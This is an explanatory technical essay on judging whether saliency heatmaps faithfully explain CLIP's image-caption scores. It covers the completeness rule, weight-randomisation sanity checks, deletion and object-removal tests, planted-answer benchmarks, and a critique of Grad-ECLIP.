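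CLIP often gives high scores to absent concepts when it misclassifies images. When it labels a chimpanzee as a siamang, a kind of gibbon, the highest-scoring caption names an animal that isn't there. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) computed heatmaps for such wrong labels on ImageNet and compared them with outlines of the main object. They attributed 9.1 per cent of the errors to the background, as when a grassy field led to the label "croquet ball". Another 46.6 per cent were confusions between similar-looking classes. Look-alike features may therefore cause high scores more often than context does, at least when the captions include many close relatives of the correct one. But these figures depend on the heatmaps being faithful, and some of the "wrong" labels named a second object that was in the photograph, such as a squirrel.

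A high score with a weak map can result from saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes to the input barely affect it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. A method that uses only that gradient would attribute almost none of the output to x.

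A low score and a strong map can also occur together in models that answer in words. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes a model comparing two pictures whose attention map highlighted the food that differed between them, but the model answered that the pictures were identical. The paper presents this as definitive proof that the model's reasoning ignored valid visual signals. That claim is too strong, because attention shows where a model gathered information but not whether the information was good enough to reveal the difference.

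### What a correct heatmap should show

One view is that a heatmap for an absent concept, such as a tractor in an image without one, should be blank because there is nothing to highlight. Bilgiç and colleagues' definition of an explanation hallucination is close to this view, since it counts heat for an absent class as a fault regardless of the score. Another view is that the heatmap should show whatever moved the score, including context and look-alike parts. For example, when Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, it highlighted some of the leaf as well as the butterfly, and they accept that the leaf may have contributed to the prediction.

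A rule called completeness helps to compare these views. It requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for a baseline, such as a black image:

$$\sum_i A_i=S(I,T)-S(I_0,T)$$

Here $A_i$ is the attribution to patch i, I is the image, $I_0$ is the baseline and T is the caption. Suppose "a tractor" has a cosine of 0.16 with the photograph and 0.15 with the black image. The lawn contributes +0.06 and the dog contributes −0.05, which gives the required total of 0.01. The correct map has two strong regions that nearly cancel out, even though the concept is absent and the score barely changes from the baseline.

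If the software clips negative values and rescales the rest, the lawn becomes 1 and the dog becomes 0. The score is only 0.01 above the baseline, but a viewer who sees one bright region would probably conclude that CLIP had found strong evidence of a tractor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* notes that people usually can't see from a picture that the values add up to the output, so it makes sense to print the total beside the map.

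A blank map would break the completeness rule here because its values add up to 0, not 0.01. But two different maps can both satisfy the rule. If the lawn contributed +0.05 and the dog −0.05, the total would be 0, so a blank map would satisfy it as well as a map showing both contributions. Only a further measurement, such as the score with the lawn removed, could show which map was right.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the output is 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and gives all the credit to the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method averages over the different orders in which the inputs could change and gives each input half the credit.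 The credits total 1 in both cases, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

The sum of the attributions also depends on the baseline's score. If the black image scored 0.20 with "a tractor", the attributions for the same photograph would have to add up to −0.04. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which is usually possible for a classifier. It may not be possible for CLIP, because its raw cosines are often well above zero. The reference scores in the second-order method of Moeller and colleagues therefore need checking.

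Many popular methods don't satisfy completeness. According to Sarpong and Commey, Integrated Gradients satisfies it, but Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and RISE do not. The total of a Grad-CAM map therefore can't show whether the heat for "a tractor" amounts to a large or small change in the score.

Which view is right depends on what the heatmap is for. A heatmap used to find objects should be blank when the captioned object is absent, but one used to explain a CLIP score should show the parts of the image that contributed to the score, even if it highlights an area without the object, such as the lawn.

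### Bicycle wheels on a car

The car photograph that Meijer and Bos paired with the caption "a bicycle" is a good test of these views. The heat moved from the wheels to the car body when the masks left more of the image visible. A blank-map rule would reject both heatmaps, since the photograph contains no bicycle.

But the wheels may be real evidence. A picture with a wheel in it is more likely to show a bicycle than a picture without one, and a model that learned from captions could reasonably use this. A wheel can raise the score for "a bicycle" even though the rest of the picture shows that the caption is false. In a separate test with an image classifier, Meijer and Bos compared the car with a picture of a bicycle. Most of the car lowered the similarity between the two images, but the wheels were not among the regions that differed strongly.

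The change in the heatmap could come from an interaction between the wheels and the rest of the car. Baniecki and colleagues give a formula for turning attributions to single patches and pairs into an ordinary heatmap. With the caption fixed, the value of patch i is

$$h_i=e_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}e_{\{i,j\}}$$

where p is the chance that a patch stays visible, $e_i$ is the patch's own share and $e_{\{i,j\}}$ is the share of a pair. Suppose the wheels contribute +0.04 on their own, but their pairs with the car body add up to −0.08, because a wheel attached to a car is poor evidence of a bicycle. The wheels' value is then +0.032 if p is 0.1, zero if p is 0.5 and −0.032 if p is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how one model can produce very different maps without any error in the method.

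When only 5 per cent of the photograph is visible, the map mostly shows how CLIP responds to isolated fragments. Such images are also unlike anything in CLIP's training data, which is why Baniecki and colleagues prefer masks that hide less. A high value of p, which leaves more of the photograph visible, is more relevant for explaining the intact photograph's score.

Meijer and Bos use red for regions that bring the image closer to the caption and blue for regions that move it away. A blue car body would be evidence against a bicycle, as one would hope, but a red one would be much harder to justify.

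### How a method can pass without using the model

Suppose someone builds a "heatmap method" for CLIP that never runs CLIP. It sends the photograph and the caption to a separate text-guided segmenter, such as Grounded SAM, and colours whatever region the segmenter returns. For "a dog", it would mark the dog. For "a tractor", a good segmenter would return nothing, so the map would be blank.

This method would do very well on an absent-concept test and score highly on overlap with hand-drawn outlines. But its maps would be the same if CLIP scored "a tractor" higher than "a dog", or if someone replaced CLIP with a random number generator.

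Even a completeness test wouldn't reveal that the heatmap's locations come from the segmenter rather than CLIP. The method's designer could divide the difference between CLIP's scores for the photograph and the black image equally among the patches in the segmenter's outline, and the values would add up to exactly that difference.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made a simpler version of this argument by comparing heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some published heatmaps and often covered the parts of an image that seemed relevant to the model's prediction.

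### Randomising the model's weights

Weight randomisation is the most direct way to detect a heatmap method that doesn't use the model. The tester replaces the trained weights with random values, usually starting with the layer nearest the output and working down, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. The segmenter's maps wouldn't change at all, and a map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the model learned.

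*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied this test to several methods for image classifiers. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even after every layer had random weights. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers used absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

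Later work found several reasons why a good method might fail this test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test images contain a single object in the centre. An untrained network may also respond mainly to that object, so similar maps before and after randomisation need not be the method's fault. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a chosen group of classes determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because its maps highlighted only the espresso after training but covered both objects when the network was untrained.

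*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* adds that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain lake, the layers above can't use it, so the patch should have low values in both maps. In networks with residual connections, information can also bypass the randomised layer. In ResNet-34, for example, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals after a single layer was randomised. CLIP's transformers also have residual connections, so a tester should check how much the scores have changed before expecting the maps to change.

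The same paper compared weight randomisation with a test that covers regions of the image and records the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on weight randomisation but clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the covering test. Ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised can therefore favour the wrong ones, especially as random noise does well on this measure.

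The result can also depend on how the tester measures similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and compared heatmaps from before and after, made with a method called SplitLRP. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests that nothing changed, but their similarity by SSIM, which compares local patterns, was only 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests a large change. It is therefore safer to report both measures and show the maps.

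A heatmap method must pass the test, but passing proves little. The segmenter could pass if its designer added noise calculated from CLIP's weights. A real method can use the weights and still describe the model wrongly, as two of the examples below show.

### Deleting regions and removing objects

The usual deletion test paints over parts of the image, and the unnatural result can lower the score by itself. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works in four steps:

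1. Group the image's patches into clusters with similar vectors, which often correspond to objects or parts of the scene.
2. For one cluster at a time, block attention to its patches in every layer of CLIP's image encoder.
3. Record how far the similarity score falls.
4. Divide each fall by the total for all clusters, and colour the clusters accordingly.

They then tested the maps on ImageNet by replacing the hottest pixels with noise and measuring the area under CLIP's accuracy curve, where lower is better. The area was 0.181 for CCI, 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, 0.342 for Grad-CAM and 0.408 for attention rollout. CCI's advantage is real but not surprising, since the method chooses regions by a similar kind of removal.

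The last step of CCI is a problem for absent concepts. If blocking the dog lowers the tractor score by 0.002 and blocking the lawn lowers it by 0.001, the map shows 0.67 and 0.33, just as it would for falls of 0.2 and 0.1. The unscaled falls from the third step are more useful because they show whether any region mattered.

Removing an object with an image editor gives a more natural picture and doesn't depend on any heatmap. To test whether the dog raised the tractor score, one can make two edited photographs. In one, lawn replaces the dog. In the other, the dog stays and the editor repaints an equally large piece of lawn. The useful quantity is

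$$E=S(I_{\text{lawn repainted}},\text{tractor})-S(I_{\text{dog removed}},\text{tractor})$$

If the scores are 0.155 and 0.130, E is 0.025, and the dog probably did raise the score. If E is about zero, strong heat on the dog is suspect. Comparing the edited photographs with each other rather than with the original corrects for only some effects of editing, because an editor may also remove the dog's shadow or leave a dog-shaped blur.

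The opposite edit keeps the object and changes its surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to make 33,000 pictures of objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 percentage points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points, so a model can be grounded for one concept and depend heavily on context for another. The editing model may have altered some objects, which would make CLIP look more dependent on backgrounds than it is.

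### Planting a known answer

Deletion and object removal estimate what a model relied on. Researchers can also build a model whose reasoning is known in advance, then check whether a heatmap method finds it.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives an example of why a model's failure needs to be distinguished from the heatmap method's. A model might have learned to infer a baseball bat from a player and a glove. A correct heatmap for "baseball bat" would then highlight those instead of the bat, which people expect it to highlight.

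Their benchmark, SMERF, reproduces this situation with small pictures that contain a letter, a large box and a small box in various combinations. In one setting, the correct answer is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise, so the letter is irrelevant. They trained networks on such rules and used new pictures of every combination to confirm that the networks followed them. They then tested ten heatmap methods, counting a map as correct if its overlap with the true evidence was above 0.5.

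When the rule depended on one object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all had some clear failures. When it depended on several objects, no method reached 0.5 on average, and maps for different rules began to look so alike that a viewer couldn't have told which rule a network was using. These were older methods tested on small networks that didn't use captions, so the result is a reason for caution about heatmaps when a model's reasoning is complex, but it doesn't measure how well current methods work for CLIP.

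One could build a similar planted test for absent concepts by training a copy of CLIP on pictures in which a small yellow square appears whenever the caption mentions a tractor. If a dog photograph with the square then gets a high score for "a tractor", and removing the square lowers the score, we know the heatmap should highlight the square. A blank map or one that highlighted the dog would be wrong. The segmenter would fail this test because it would find no tractor and return nothing.

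#### Heat in a region the network cannot use

Another kind of planted test makes part of the image irrelevant by design. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau used one to study class activation mapping (CAM) methods, the family that includes Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (IJCAI 2025). They trained a version of the VGG16 image classifier with some connections permanently set to zero, so that nothing in the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels could affect the output. This "dead zone" covers 24 per cent of the image. The network still chose the correct ImageNet class 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent without the restriction.

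They then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one in the dead zone and one above it. A correct heatmap would have no heat in the dead zone. They measured the L2 norm of the heat there (the square root of the sum of squared values) as a percentage of the L2 norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49 per cent.

| Method | Two photographs combined | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
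| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method tested except HiResCAM put heat in the dead zone, and Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map. Grad-CAM put heat there even though it had passed the weight randomisation test, so a method can depend on the model's weights and still highlight a part of the image that the model can't use.

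This happens because these methods give each activation map a single weight for all positions. Suppose an activation map has a value of 4 at both the upper and the lower object. The gradient is 0.5 at the upper object and 0 at the lower one, because nothing there can affect the network's output. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over these two positions to get 0.25, so it gives both objects a heat of 1. HiResCAM multiplies the activation at each position by the gradient at that position, which gives 2 for the upper object and 0 for the lower one.

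The experiment used a convolutional classifier, so its percentages don't apply to CLIP's transformer. But Grad-CAM averages gradients the same way when applied to CLIP. A heatmap for "tractor" that covers the dog could therefore come from a feature that was active on the dog but raised the score only elsewhere in the picture.

### Why Grad-ECLIP's maps look better than the model they explain

Grad-ECLIP's maps usually look convincing, and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that they change visibly when a ViT-B/16 model's weights are randomised. But Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* that the maps explain a different model from the one people use.

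The problem starts in the last attention layer of the image encoder, where CLIP normally has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights over the patches. To compute a heatmap, Grad-ECLIP replaces them with a single head but keeps CLIP's trained parameters, with no further training. Cui and Fan found that this change lowered CLIP's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photographs from 55.9 to 2.2 per cent.

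They also scored two images, A and B, each with its own caption and with the other's. The scores are cosines multiplied by 100. The last row shows D, the crossed difference from the section on control captions. D is clearly positive when the scores depend on the right combination of image and caption.

| | Original CLIP | Modified CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, own caption | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| Image B, own caption | 35.06 | 17.50 |
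| Image A, caption of B | 14.11 | 15.71 |
| Image B, caption of A | 16.26 | 22.53 |
| D | 33.79 | −3.19 |

The modified model gives its highest score to a wrong pair. Its heatmaps for the correct pairs still look good, and Cui and Fan explain why by rewriting Grad-ECLIP's formula. In a single-head layer, the class token collects the weighted sum $o_c=\sum_i a_iv_{ic}$, where $a_i$ is the attention to patch i and $v_{ic}$ is channel c of its value vector. The chain rule then gives

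$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}=\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}$$

The right-hand side is the main part of Grad-ECLIP's heat. It measures how quickly the score would rise if the class token attended more to patch i, whether or not it attends to that patch now. Estimating the patch's contribution would require multiplying this rate by the real attention $a_i$. Grad-ECLIP instead multiplies it by the "loosened" attention, which is much more even across patches.

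For example, suppose patch 1 has an attention of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.02, and patch 2 has 0.001 and 0.10. Multiplying the two gives estimated contributions of 0.01 and 0.0001, so patch 1 matters a hundred times as much. If the loosened attention is 0.5 for both, their heat is 0.01 and 0.05, and patch 2 looks five times as important. In Cui and Fan's terms, the heatmap is closer to showing where the model should ideally look than where it does look.

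They tested this explanation by adjusting only the modified model's attention weights to raise its score for the correct caption. As the score rose, maps based on the real attention improved. The loosened attention stayed the same because its formula doesn't use those weights.

Cui and Fan conclude from this that a heatmap should be faithful to the original model and that it should match how well the model performs. The fall in accuracy is strong evidence that Grad-ECLIP breaks the first principle. The second is less convincing as a general rule, because a model can be wrong because of one well-defined region, like the black sheep that raised a classifier's score for "cow", and a faithful heatmap of that mistake would look neat.

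The maps are also of some use for the original CLIP. In the deletion test by Agarwal and colleagues, Grad-ECLIP did better than every method except their own, so the regions it highlights tend to matter when the label is correct. Maps for absent concepts are harder to interpret. For "a tractor", a patch of lawn could get strong heat because more attention to it would raise the score, even if CLIP gave it almost no attention. Multiplying the same gradients by the original model's attention, separately for each head, would show how much of that heat remains.
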